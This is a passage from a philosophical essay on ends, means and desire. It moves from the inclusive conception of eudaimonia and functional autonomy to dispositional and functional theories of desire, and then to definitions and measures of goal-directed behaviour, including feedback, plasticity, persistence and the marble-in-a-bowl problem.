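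Ackrill's Aristotle avoids this problem because *eudaimonia* is closer to "the best possible life" than to a feeling such as comfort or pleasure. It consists in doing well, not in something that doing well produces. Painting can be part of a life in the ordinary sense, so Ruth can paint both for its own sake and for the sake of a life that includes it. In Ackrill's view, happiness is the most final end because it includes all the final ends. He can appeal to Aristotle's remark that we do not count happiness as one good among others, since if we did, adding even the smallest good would make it more desirable.

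In *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, Hardie (1965) calls this the *inclusive* conception of the end, and thinks Aristotle confuses it with another, on which one pursuit dominates the rest. If painting dominated Ruth's life, she might keep accounts to pay for her studio and see friends to cheer herself up between pictures. On the inclusive conception, her friendships matter to her in their own right, just as painting does.

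Does Ruth have an end that includes the others? Hardie observes that anyone can recognise that pursuing one thing too eagerly may mean losing others he cares about, and suggests that everyone who reflects plans his own life to this extent. Ruth does this when she stops painting at six on Fridays, but she would also stop if she simply wanted two things and did not want to lose either. If "happiness" is just a name for the list of things she wants, we learn nothing more about her from hearing that she paints for the sake of happiness. We would learn something if she wanted the things on the list to fit together. She might, for instance, give up an enjoyable commission because it did not belong in the sort of life she was trying to lead.

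### Working out what the end is

Often a person does not yet know what belongs in that life. Ruth can deliberate about this without already having a definite end, even if Aristotle is right that we deliberate about means and not about ends. As the essay *Means and Ends* notes, the Greek phrase translated as "means" literally refers to things *toward* the end. These can include the end's constituents as well as ways to bring it about.

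David Wiggins builds on this reading in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975). He says a person deliberating typically starts with a very vague description of what she wants, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. She needs to work out what would count as a satisfying profession for her, and which of the candidates she could manage, before she needs to know what would cause one.

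Suppose Ruth wanted to do something with her life besides keeping accounts. She tried a choir, then evening classes in Italian, and then painting, which she decided was the sort of thing she had been looking for. This makes painting a constitutive means to her end, not an instrumental one. Henry Richardson describes the relation more exactly in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person specifies an end by adding relevant details, such as when, where or how to pursue it, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. If Ruth paints from life three mornings a week, she does something with her life besides keeping accounts, but she could also have done that by singing in the choir.

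Wiggins offers no rule for deciding which specification of an end is better. He thinks a person has to be alert to what matters in her situation. Sometimes she discovers what she cares about only when she sees what a proposal would involve. Richardson adds that she can look for a way to specify her ends so that they support one another. Ruth might consider what she wants from painting and from friendship together, and so decide to paint in company or to keep Fridays free.

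This seems a realistic description of how people arrive at their pursuits, but the process can be hard to tell apart from a change of mind. Ruth may have found out in the painting class what she had wanted all along, or she may have been bored, happened to enjoy the class, and acquired a new desire. Her earlier desire may have been too vague for there to be a fact about which happened.

### Pursuits that outlive their purpose

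People also keep doing things after their original reason for doing them is gone. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this *functional autonomy* in a 1937 paper, *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*. A former sailor still longs for the sea though he no longer needs it for a living, and a craftsman still works carefully though his income no longer depends on it. Allport was arguing against psychologists who explained adult motives by a few instincts or infantile drives. He said an adult's motive may have grown out of such a drive, but the connection is now only historical, like that between a tree and the seed that no longer feeds it.

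Allport's sailor resembles Mill's miser, but Mill thinks the miser's money has become part of his happiness, whereas Allport does not place the sailor's longing under any larger end. If Ruth took up painting to calm her nerves after an illness and still paints now that her nerves are fine, Allport would say painting has become a motive of its own.

The main criticism is that Allport describes the change without explaining it. People drop most activities that no longer serve their purpose, so we need to know why they keep some. David McClelland suggested in 1942 that apparently autonomous motives might be habits that had not yet died out. An activity might also continue because it has acquired a new purpose. If Ruth's friends now admire her pictures, she may paint for their admiration, and would lose interest if they stopped looking. Allport later distinguished activities that merely persist,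 such as routines, from interests that have become part of a person's sense of who she is. The distinction clarifies which cases he had in mind but does not explain how a means becomes such an interest.

### Would she drop it?

One way to compare these accounts is to ask whether a person would drop an activity if she could secure its end in some other way. Aristotle uses a related test when he says we would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even "if nothing resulted from them". He imagines that the activity no longer produces the result. Imagining that the result comes from somewhere else is closer to what experimenters do when they offer an animal or a person a substitute.

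Suppose again that Ruth took up painting to calm her nerves, but this time she still needs calming, and a pill would now work just as well.

| What painting is to Ruth | What she does once she has the pill |
|---|---|
| An instrumental means to calm | Stops painting |
| The object of a particular passion | Keeps painting, since she was never after calm alone |
| A former means that has become part of her happiness | Keeps painting, and would be unhappy if she had to stop |
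| One of several activities that make up a good life | Keeps painting, as long as it leaves room for the others |
| Her specification of a vaguer end | Keeps painting, unless something else now seems a better answer to what she wanted |
| A functionally autonomous motive | Keeps painting, with or without any need for calm |

The test is good at identifying a purely instrumental means, but Ruth keeps painting in all the other cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. Mill and Allport agree on how she started, so we might ask whether painting still contributes to her happiness. A craftsman who cannot bring himself to do sloppy work, and wishes he could, fits Allport's description better than Mill's. If Ruth paints in answer to a vague wish for something more, she can be disappointed in painting even when it goes well, and start looking for something else.

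It is harder to tell whether she has a passion for painting or wants it as part of a good life. If painting begins to take time from her friends, and she paints less because she wants a life with both in it, she seems to treat them as parts of a whole. But Butler also expects self-love to restrain a passion that threatens a person's happiness, so he too would predict that she paints less.

The test also fails when the end is happiness. If painting is part of the happiness Ruth wants, she cannot have that happiness without painting, just as the cook cannot make her persimmon salad without persimmons. We can still ask whether Ruth would accept a different good life, with music in place of painting. If she would, painting may have been one way of realising something more general that she wanted, or she may simply like music as much as painting.

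Even in a simple case, behaviour can mislead us about a person's aims. Suppose Ruth inherits enough to live on but keeps doing the shop's accounts. She may enjoy the work, like the people in the shop, or be slow to change her habits. Or she may have wanted to *earn* her living, in which case the inheritance hasn't given her what she was working for. If she resigns instead, it doesn't follow that she worked only for the money. She might have enjoyed the accounts for their own sake but enjoyed painting more, which she can now do all day.

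If a person has two sufficient reasons for doing something and we remove one, she will carry on, and we will learn only that the other is sufficient. Richardson (1992) reads Aristotle as claiming that people would seek virtue and pleasure for themselves even if these contributed nothing to happiness, and would seek them for their contribution to happiness even if they did not want them for themselves. Similarly, if Ruth paints both because she loves it and because it calms her nerves, we would have to remove each reason in turn to identify both. We could give her a pill for her nerves and see whether she still paints, but to learn whether she would paint for her nerves alone, we would have to make her stop loving it.

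## What kind of state is a desire, if many different actions can express it?

Because she wants bread, Ana may go to the bakery on Monday, go to the supermarket on Tuesday, and bake her own on Sunday, when both are shut. Her desire cannot be a tendency to make one particular movement, so we need another account of the single state that all these actions express.

Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, observe that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that a desire is essentially a state that moves people to act, though few have defended this in detail. In the most common version, a desire is a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, which exists whether or not those conditions arise. Ana can therefore want bread while she is asleep, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

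### Whatever she believes will work

The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs as follows, where *p* stands for a state of affairs such as Ana's having bread:

To desire *p* is to be disposed to act so as to bring about *p*.

This definition covers too much. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in ways that result in stuttering, so the definition implies that she wants to stutter. It also implies that the woman who mistook petrol for gin wanted to drink petrol, since she was about to drink it.

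Robert Stalnaker's definition, from *Inquiry* (1984), adds a reference to beliefs. As Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a blog post, quotes it, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This gives the right answer about the petrol, because if the woman's beliefs had been true, she would have got a gin and tonic. It is less clear that it deals with the stutter, since stuttering brings about stuttering whatever the speaker believes. Michael Smith's version does better:

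To desire *p* is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about *p*.

The woman with the stutter does not look for ways to stutter and then use them. She would go on stuttering even if she had no beliefs about what makes her do it.

Beliefs also help explain how one desire can produce different actions. Ana's desire determines what she is trying to get, but how she tries to get it depends on her beliefs. When she learns that the bakery is closed, her belief changes and so does her route, but her desire can stay the same.

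### One kind of manifestation or several

Some dispositions show themselves in only one way. Sugar, for example, shows its solubility only by dissolving. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle called such dispositions *single-track* and contrasted them with others that show themselves in many ways. He remarked that to convey the particular pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe what the heroine did, said, thought and felt in a thousand different situations.

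Ana's desire is more like solubility or more like pride depending on how we describe what she does. Walking to a shop and kneading dough are different movements, but both are attempts to get bread. Smith defines desire in terms of such attempts, so on his theory a desire has one kind of manifestation, which includes indefinitely many movements.

Others think that a desire has several kinds of manifestation, even when described this generally. According to John Hyman, in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2014), a desire shows itself in behaviour aimed at satisfying it and in feelings, such as disappointment when it is frustrated. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, writing in Lauria and Deonna's collection, hold that a standing desire is a profile of several dispositions, which must include an inclination to do what one thinks will help satisfy it. They doubt that a disposition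 to feel pleasure is also necessary, because a person can badly want to attend a relative's funeral without being disposed to enjoy it. A disposition to feel relief seems to them a better candidate.

Maria Alvarez also thinks that a desire consists of several dispositions, but she adds a condition. As Döring and Eker report her view, a person cannot have a desire over a period unless at least one of these dispositions shows itself in that time, though no particular one has to. A glass can be fragile for a century without showing any sign of it, but it would be strange to insist that a man had wanted bread all along if he never reached for it, thought about it, missed it or was glad to see it. The condition has to apply to a desire's whole duration rather than to every stretch of it, or Ana would stop wanting bread whenever she slept without dreaming.

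If Hyman and Alvarez are right, where Ana walks is not an observer's only evidence of what she wants. Suppose she wants the baker's company but goes to the supermarket because she has to eat. She behaves as though she wanted bread, but she may look sad as she carries her loaf home.

### Explaining an action or redescribing it

A doctor in one of Molière's plays explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. It can seem just as empty to say that Ana went to the bakery because she was disposed to do what she thought would get her bread.

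In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay grants that we explain nothing if we say only that a person acted because she had a desire. Saying *which* desire she had does explain something, because many different desires can lead to the same action. If we know that Ana went to the bakery for bread and not for the baker's company, we can better predict what she will do when it is closed. Even Molière's doctor, who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", rules out other causes of the patient's sleep, such as boredom.

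A more serious worry is that these dispositions hold only other things being equal. Ana may want bread but want even more to stay in bed. Döring and Eker describe a dilemma: we can try to list everything that has to be equal, which looks hopeless, or leave the list open, in which case we seem to be saying that Ana will go out for bread unless she doesn't. Milligan similarly objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if we are generous enough about what triggers a disposition, it becomes trivially true that everyone with a desire has a matching disposition, because people would of course bring about what they want if they could and nothing else prevented it.

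The theory is informative only if we let some behaviour count against it. Suppose that Ana has money and a free morning, knows that the supermarket is open, and has nothing else she would rather do. If she stays on the sofa, and does so every day for a month, we should conclude that she does not want bread rather than look for some hidden way in which other things were not equal.

Philosophers also disagree about whether desires cause the actions they explain. Hyman thinks that explaining an action by a disposition is one way of giving its cause. This helps him account for a well-known case of Donald Davidson's, in which a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. The climber's desire caused the loosening, but the loosening did not manifest that desire, whereas a walk to the bakery manifests a desire for bread.

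Finlay thinks that a desire which is active at a given moment consists of mental activity that the person takes to further the desired end, such as looking for means, weighing them and forming an intention. He denies that such a desire is a disposition. He imagines Jason, who desires his brother's wife, Libby, but never acts on the desire or lets anyone see it. Jason may still count the separation from Libby against a job abroad, if only for a moment before he recoils from the thought. On this account, a desire happens before the action and can lead to it, so mentioning the desire is different from redescribing the action. The account covers only active desires. Finlay allows that when we say a sleeping person wants something, we are ascribing a disposition to her, but he thinks it is a disposition to desire.

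### Double faults and radios

Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to Smith's kind of definition. A tennis player believes that if he serves in a certain way, he will double-fault. The belief makes him so nervous that he serves in exactly that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will make him double-fault, but he does not want to double-fault.

One answer is that the player's disposition is too narrow to count as a desire. Smith's definition requires him to be disposed to take *whatever* actions he believes will bring about the fault. A player who wanted to double-fault, perhaps to lose quickly and catch a train, could hit two balls over the fence. The nervous player is not disposed to do this, even though he knows it would work.

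The same answer helps with a case of Graham Oddie's, which Atheist Ethicist also quotes. A demon plants a chip in the brain of a man called Radioman, which makes him turn on a radio within reach whenever he believes he can. It is odd to say that Radioman wants radios to be on. As Oddie describes it, the chip disposes Radioman to do one thing to the radios near him. Someone who wanted radios to be on would also buy batteries and object when people switched radios off.

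But we could imagine a better chip that made Radioman buy batteries too, or a player so anxious that he committed any fault he thought of. If these are still not cases of desire, we need something besides the range of actions to explain why.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain what makes a state a desire by its *function*, or what it is for. The heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but only pumping is its function. Likewise, a belief that one is about to double-fault may cause a double fault, but that is not the belief's function, whereas the function of a desire is to bring about the thing desired. On this view, a desire can also fail. Ana's desire for bread would still have the function of getting her bread on a day when it moved her to do nothing, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping.

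On the functional theory, Ana's walks and her baking express one desire because they are all ways in which a single state does its job. It is less clear how a desire gets its function when it is too new to have an evolutionary history, like a desire to own a particular watch. One answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the systems that produce action have their own function, which they perform by satisfying whatever desires the person has. The encyclopedia also raises an objection that the tennis case does not. Some philosophers hold that judging something good can move a person to act without any desire. If moving people to act is part of what such judgments are for, the functional theory does not distinguish them from desires.

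### Desires that no action could serve

Timothy Schroeder objects that people can want things that action is ill-suited to bring about. A person might want pi to be a rational number, or want never to have been born. She might also want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does.

One can reply that these are only wishes. Döring and Eker find some support for this in grammar, since we say "I wish that I had been there" but not "I want that I had been there". The reply seems right about pi and about never having been born, but less convincing about the committee, which has yet to decide and may well decide in her favour. She could lie awake over the decision and be overjoyed at the result.

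Another reply is that the disposition to act exists even here, though it can never be exercised. In an example from Döring and Eker, John would love to see the Belle Époque and has no interest in the early Middle Ages. Time travel is impossible, but he would choose the Belle Époque if he thought he could travel to either, so we can credit him with an inclination to visit the Belle Époque but not the early Middle Ages. Finlay's account also covers John. A person who longs for something impossible may still look for a way to get it, at least until he remembers that there is none, and Finlay counts this as a rudimentary form of pursuing the end.

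These replies save the claim that desires involve some tendency to act, but they make the tendency nearly undetectable. If John differs from other people only in what he would do in a time machine, we know about his desire from what he says and feels. Milligan thinks such desires can also be serious, because their seriousness can come from our concern for other people. For example, a woman might want her brother not to have suffered before he died. Calling this desire idle would be misleading, although she can do nothing about it.

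### What stays the same when the actions differ

Some philosophers conclude that action is not essential to desire. Galen Strawson holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. He imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures who cannot act but have feelings about the weather, and he thinks they want the weather that would please them. On this theory, Ana has the same desire on Monday and Tuesday because having bread would please her on both days.

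Schroeder holds instead that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. When Ana gets bread, however she gets it, a signal in her brain strengthens the tendencies that led to it. If the supermarket's bread turns out to be good, she will be more likely to go there the next time the bakery is shut. Her desire is the same on both days because bread serves as the reward on both.

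Each theory has trouble when the kind of evidence it relies on conflicts with the other evidence about what someone wants. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, describes a depressed friend who cannot feel much joy at the news of your promotion but has not stopped wanting you to do well. Strawson could say that the friend still has the disposition but depression is blocking it. But if the depression lasted for years, this would be no easier to check than the claim about John and the time machine. Schroeder's theory allows that a creature could want sunny days without being pleased by them or moved to do anything about them, which is hard to believe.

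Strawson's and Schroeder's theories also explain less than Smith's about why these actions all express one desire. On their theories, Ana's trip to the supermarket is a normal effect of her desire, but she could have had the desire without being inclined to go. Smith's definition makes being inclined to act part of wanting bread. That is an advantage when there are actions to explain, but it doesn't help with the Weather Watchers, who have no dispositions to act. A theory that treats desire as a profile of several dispositions can count pleasure and learning as further signs of the same desire without making either essential.

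### From the end to the means

Even if a desire for bread is partly a tendency to do what will get bread, it may seem puzzling that wanting one thing should move a person to do another, and Thomas Nagel thought this needed explaining. Thirst might naturally lead someone to drink, he said, but it is harder to see how it leads her to put a coin in a slot. She also has to understand money and vending machines, and we need to know how this understanding combines with her thirst to produce the action.

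Nagel and Christine Korsgaard suspect that desire alone cannot motivate us to take the means to our ends. Korsgaard says we can imagine a being who worked out the means to her ends and was not moved to take them. Perhaps human psychology happens to carry motivation from ends to means, but then it would be only luck that we do what makes sense. Nagel and Korsgaard think a rational person takes the means because she recognises a reason to take them.

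Finlay argues that there is no gap between desiring an end and being motivated towards what one believes to be the means. He assumes, as he thinks his opponents do, that to desire an end is to have some motivation towards it. But many ends are not things that a person can do. A father may want his children to be happy, but their being happy is not an action he can perform. Nor does he simply want to make them happy, since he would get what he wants if they became happy without his help. So his motivation must be towards making it the case that they are happy. To believe that something is a means to their happiness is to believe that it would make them happy or help to. The father's motivation towards the end is therefore already a motivation towards whatever he believes to be the means.

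On this view, the coin looks puzzling only because of how we describe the action. If we asked the thirsty person what she was doing, she would say she was getting a drink. Korsgaard imagines a being who is never moved towards what she believes to be the means to her ends. On the same view, such a being does not really desire those ends.

The argument depends on its starting point. If the Weather Watchers are possible, a creature can have desires without any motivation, and we still have to explain why our desires motivate us. Finlay also has to allow that people often want something but do not take the only means they can see. In his example, a man who wants a soda keeps his commemorative quarters rather than put them in the machine. Finlay says the man's desire can survive as a tendency to look out for another way of getting one. This is plausible, but it means the argument guarantees little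 motivation, since a person can desire an end, in Finlay's sense, and do no more than stay alert for ways to achieve it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who wants an end also comes to *want* the means. On the usual view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone who wants an end and concludes that something would make it more likely acquires an instrumental desire for that thing. If she is rational, the new desire is stronger the more she wants the end and the more useful the means appears. Finlay thinks no second desire is needed. Ruth, who takes on extra accounts to pay for her fortnight by the sea, might well say she does not want to do them but has to. But she may also ring round for clients and be cross when one cancels, much as if she did want the work.

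Some desires that come from another desire are for a constitutive means to its end, not an instrumental one. Suppose Ruth wants, for its own sake, to be a good friend to Tom, who is in hospital. Her desire for a train ticket is instrumental, but visiting him would itself be a way of being a good friend. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call a desire like hers to visit Tom a *realizer desire*.

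Nagel's puzzle does not arise for realizer desires. In Davidson's example, a man turns on the light by flipping a switch. These are two descriptions of one action, so his desire to turn on the light does not have to be passed on to a second action. But realizer desires can differ from one another as much as instrumental ones do. To be a good friend, Ruth may visit Tom, lend him money, and say nothing about his new girlfriend. An observer who knew all of Ruth's beliefs about cause and effect might still not see what these have in common, because he would also need to know what she thinks friendship consists in.

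### What exactly does she want?

So far we have identified desires by their objects, such as bread or a fish, as people do when they report them. Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, argues that such reports can be true without saying exactly what the person wants. Fiona wants to catch a fish. If she catches a poisoned minnow, she has caught a fish but not got what she wanted, because only an edible fish big enough for a meal would satisfy her. Her desire is more specific than the words "to catch a fish".

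One might reply that the minnow does satisfy Fiona's desire, and merely leaves *her* dissatisfied. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) therefore argue for Fara's conclusion from what people are disposed to do, without relying on intuitions about when people get what they want. Millie, who is eating a biscuit, says that she wants to drink some milk but that the milk in the fridge has gone off. Nothing stops her from drinking the spoiled milk, but she is not disposed to. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so drinking spoiled milk must not satisfy hers.

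Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that Millie wants milk as well as fresh milk. She does not have to take back her claim that she wants milk when someone points out that she wants fresh milk. She is like a man who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and says that he lives in Paris. His claim is true, though he could have been more specific. By contrast, a woman who lives just outside Paris and says at a party that she lives in Paris has to take it back if someone presses her.

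Or perhaps Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but doesn't because she wishes not to be sick. Portia, similarly, wants a Porsche but decides against it because the cost would ruin her. But Portia is still drawn to the car, whereas nothing about spoiled milk appeals to Millie. Grant and Phillips-Brown add a case in which nothing holds the person back. Trina wants somebody to plant a tree that will hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*, but the only trees available are bonsais. She would not mind a bonsai in the garden, but she makes no effort to get one.

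If this is right, Smith's definition needs a correction. Millie wants to drink milk, but she is not disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk. She is disposed to do what she believes will satisfy her desire, and the usual report of that desire does not fully specify what would satisfy it. The report's words may still follow from the full content of her desire, as "she drinks milk" follows from "she drinks fresh milk", but that is not enough to make a report of a desire true. A person can want to die quickly without wanting to die, even though "she dies" follows from "she dies quickly".

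The phrase "the same desire" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the same report is true of two people, or that the same things would satisfy them. Suppose a boy fishing beside Fiona wants something for his aquarium. Both want to catch a fish, but he would be delighted with a healthy minnow and she would throw it back. If he uses a net and she uses a rod, their equipment differs because they have different ends in the second sense, even though they may seem to be pursuing one end by different means.

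The second sense is more exact, but it is hard to know how many conditions to include. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora might protest that she has not got what she wants if her tea is stale, contains arsenic or comes from a robber. If all such conditions belong to the content of her desire, hardly any two people ever want the same thing. Some of them may instead belong to other desires, such as a desire not to be poisoned. The contrast between Portia and Millie suggests that we can decide by asking whether the rejected thing has any appeal.

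We may not be able to answer that question from Ana's behaviour. Suppose that on the morning when the bakery is closed, she goes to the supermarket, finds only sliced white bread, and leaves without it. She may have wanted it a little but thought it overpriced, like Portia with her Porsche. Or her desire for bread may never have included sliced white. She walks home empty-handed in both cases, and an observer might instead conclude that she had wanted the baker's company.

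## When is behaviour directed at an end?

An observer who sees Ana come home without bread may be wrong about what she went out for, but he is surely right that she went out for something. If the wind blew her hat down the same street, he would not say that the hat was after something. So far we have explained this difference by Ana's desires and beliefs. Biologists and engineers wanted an explanation that would also cover bacteria and guided missiles, which we can't ask about their beliefs. Many of them looked for it in the use of different means to the same end.

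### Romeo and the iron filings

William James gave the classic statement of the idea in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet if nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings have a fixed path, and whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and "the path may be modified indefinitely".

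James makes the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water collect under an upturned jar and stay there. A frog that needs air explores until it finds its way down and out under the rim. The frog moves away from the air in order to reach it. This is more than getting round an obstacle, since a stream can flow round a rock but cannot flow uphill out of a hollow.

James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them are the mark of a mind. Most of the later writers kept the idea that varying the means is the mark of pursuing an end, but dropped the claim about minds because they wanted their accounts to cover plants and machines.

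### Feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed *negative feedback* as a mechanism that could vary the means to an end. In negative feedback, a system uses a signal from its goal to reduce its error. For example, a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship turns its rudder whenever it points away from the sound, so it stays on course even if the ship turns. The torpedo responds to its present error, so we can explain its course without supposing that the future collision causes it. By contrast, a frog that strikes at a fly cannot correct the strike once it has begun.

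Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that the same analysis fitted machines and animals, partly because both could fail in the same way. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target, overcorrects, and swings ever more widely. Patients with damage to the cerebellum make similar swings when they lift a glass of water to their lips, and spill the water.

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) describes how a creature's behaviour must fit its surroundings, whatever mechanism produces the fit. Suppose a falcon is diving at a pigeon. Both birds' courses depend on where the pigeon was a moment ago. If the pigeon had been further to the left, both courses would have been different, but they would still have met. Sommerhoff calls this *directive correlation*. A response is directively correlated with a circumstance, with respect to a later outcome, if some earlier factor affects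 both, and if varying that factor within a certain range would always give a matching pair of response and circumstance. The outcome occurs if and only if the pair matches. The definition therefore depends on what the falcon would have done as well as on what it did.

### One thermostat, two definitions

R. B. Braithwaite's definition, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), concerns the range of conditions under which a goal is reached. Let *e* be the initial state of a system, *f* a set of conditions in its surroundings, and Γ the type of event that is the goal. Together, *e* and *f* determine a chain of causes and effects. Braithwaite calls the set of conditions under which the chain ends in Γ the *variancy*:

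φ = { f : the chain determined by e and f ends in Γ }

Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to Γ if the variancy has more than one member, and it is more plastic the larger the variancy is. If we know that all the conditions a system will meet fall within its variancy, we can predict that it will reach the goal even if we don't know which route it will take.

Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel, who discussed thirst and vending machines) also considers what happens inside the system. Tugby sets out Nagel's definition in *Teleology*. A system S, made up of several parts, is in a goal state G. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. S is *directively organised* towards G if, when a primary variation within a certain range occurs, other parts change so that S stays in G or returns to it. Nagel adds that the states of the parts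 must be independent, meaning that the state of one part at a given moment must be compatible with any state of the others at the same moment.

Suppose a house loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, or 0.2 kilowatts if a window is open. The boiler can supply up to 3 kilowatts, and the thermostat is set to 20 degrees. The house reaches 20 degrees as long as the outside temperature is between −10 and 20 with the window shut, or between 5 and 20 with it open. These conditions make up Braithwaite's variancy. A stove that gave out a steady 2 kilowatts would bring the house to 20 degrees only if the outside temperature was exactly 0 with the window shut, or exactly 10 with it open. Strictly, those two conditions make the stove plastic too, but only minimally.

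To apply Nagel's definition, suppose that it is 10 degrees outside and the window is shut. The house loses 1 kilowatt of heat, and the boiler supplies 1 kilowatt on average. Opening the window raises the loss to 2 kilowatts. This rise is a primary variation, because the house would cool to 15 degrees if the boiler kept supplying 1 kilowatt. But as the room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, the boiler runs for twice as long, and the house returns to 20 degrees. The loss and the supply are independent in Nagel's sense, because if we cut the wire between the thermostat and the boiler, any rate of loss could occur with any rate of supply.

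The definitions give different answers for a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees in any weather. Its variancy is large, but no part of it compensates for a change in another part, so Nagel would not count it as directed at 12 degrees. Nagel's answer seems better.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Nagel distinguishes *plasticity*, reaching a goal by different routes or from different starting points, from *persistence*, adjusting when something threatens to prevent the goal. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn both into measurements. They point out that on a line or a flat surface, something that moves at random will eventually reach any given point, unless a boundary or a force keeps it away. We therefore have to ask how a creature gets to its goal, as well as whether it gets there from many starting points.

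They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves a creature makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move would do so. P is 1 if every move is towards the goal and 0 if the creature does no better than chance. Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of the line that relates the length of a creature's path to its starting distance from the goal. If the creature always goes straight to the goal, each extra metre of distance adds a metre to its path, and Q is 1.

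Lee and McShea applied the measures to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts it rose towards one end. The bacteria swim straight, then tumble and set off in a random direction, and they swim straight for longer when the concentration is rising. In one part of the channel, 14,510 of their 27,803 moves (52 per cent) were up the gradient. Half would be up the gradient if the bacteria moved at random, so their persistence there was only 0.04, and it was similar in most of the channel. To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea considered the bacteria that reached a line drawn across the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 for one line and 0.50 for another nearer the source.

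They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Across forty trials, he first felt the heat at an average of about four grid units from the source. When he was one to two units away, 89 of his 136 moves (65 per cent) took him closer, compared with the 38 per cent expected by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.44. His plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added nearly six steps to his path.

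Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity and the person did the reverse. They warn against comparing the two species because the experiments were very different. For instance, some of the person's low plasticity comes from counting his steps along the grid but measuring his starting distance in a straight line. Still, the two components could vary separately. Someone who zigzags towards her goal, getting slightly closer with almost every step, is persistent but takes a very long path. Someone who mostly dawdles and occasionally dashes towards it has low persistence but may take a shorter path.

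We cannot use the measures to identify a creature's goal, and Lee and McShea do not claim that we can, because we have to choose a goal before we can count the moves towards it. The two lines across the channel were arbitrary and, as far as anyone knows, meant nothing to the bacteria. Yet the bacteria scored quite well with respect to both, and better with respect to the one further from the source. So the place that gives a creature the highest plasticity may not be its goal, since the creature may only be passing through on its way somewhere else.

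### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if we push it, it rolls back. Its behaviour seems both plastic and persistent, but few people would say it has a goal.

One reply is that a marble in a bowl does have a goal, to a small degree. Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to say this of a magnetic compass. Tugby takes the reply seriously, since the marble returns to the bottom only from a narrow range of positions and does nothing to get back into the bowl if removed. Nagel objected that nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium would then have a goal, and the concept would no longer distinguish anything.

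James's test would exclude the marble. If we glue a matchstick across its path, the marble stops there, like the filings at the card. The thermostat would do little better, because if the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps closing the circuit and does not switch to another source of heat. A test strict enough to exclude the marble may therefore exclude most of the machines that inspired these theories.

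Nagel relied on his requirement that the parts be independent to exclude the marble, since the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that restores it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries several ways of making this requirement precise and finds a counterexample to each. A pendulum hung from a rubber band that stretches as the temperature changes has two independent variables, but it is not goal-directed. Neither is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, although two independent forces restore it. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which keep the blood about 90 per cent water although each responds only to the blood.

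Another version requires the disturbance to be independent of the correction, except for any match that the system itself brings about. Nagel needed this exception because the correction matches the disturbance in any system that works. In a steam engine, a device called a governor keeps the speed steady, but if we disconnect it, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because if we smash the bowl, the force that displaces the marble no longer produces a force that returns it.

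Requiring a complicated mechanism does not help either. Bedau describes a pendulum hanging from a second pendulum, with a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This system is very complicated, but it has no goal.

Requiring negative feedback works better because it distinguishes a thermostat from a marble in a bowl. The thermostat has a part that registers the temperature and another that acts on the result, whereas nothing in the bowl registers where the marble is. Bedau thinks accounts based on internal mechanisms face similar problems, but his pendulum examples do not show this, since none of the pendulums has a sensor that controls its movement.

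### Does a goal have to be good for something?

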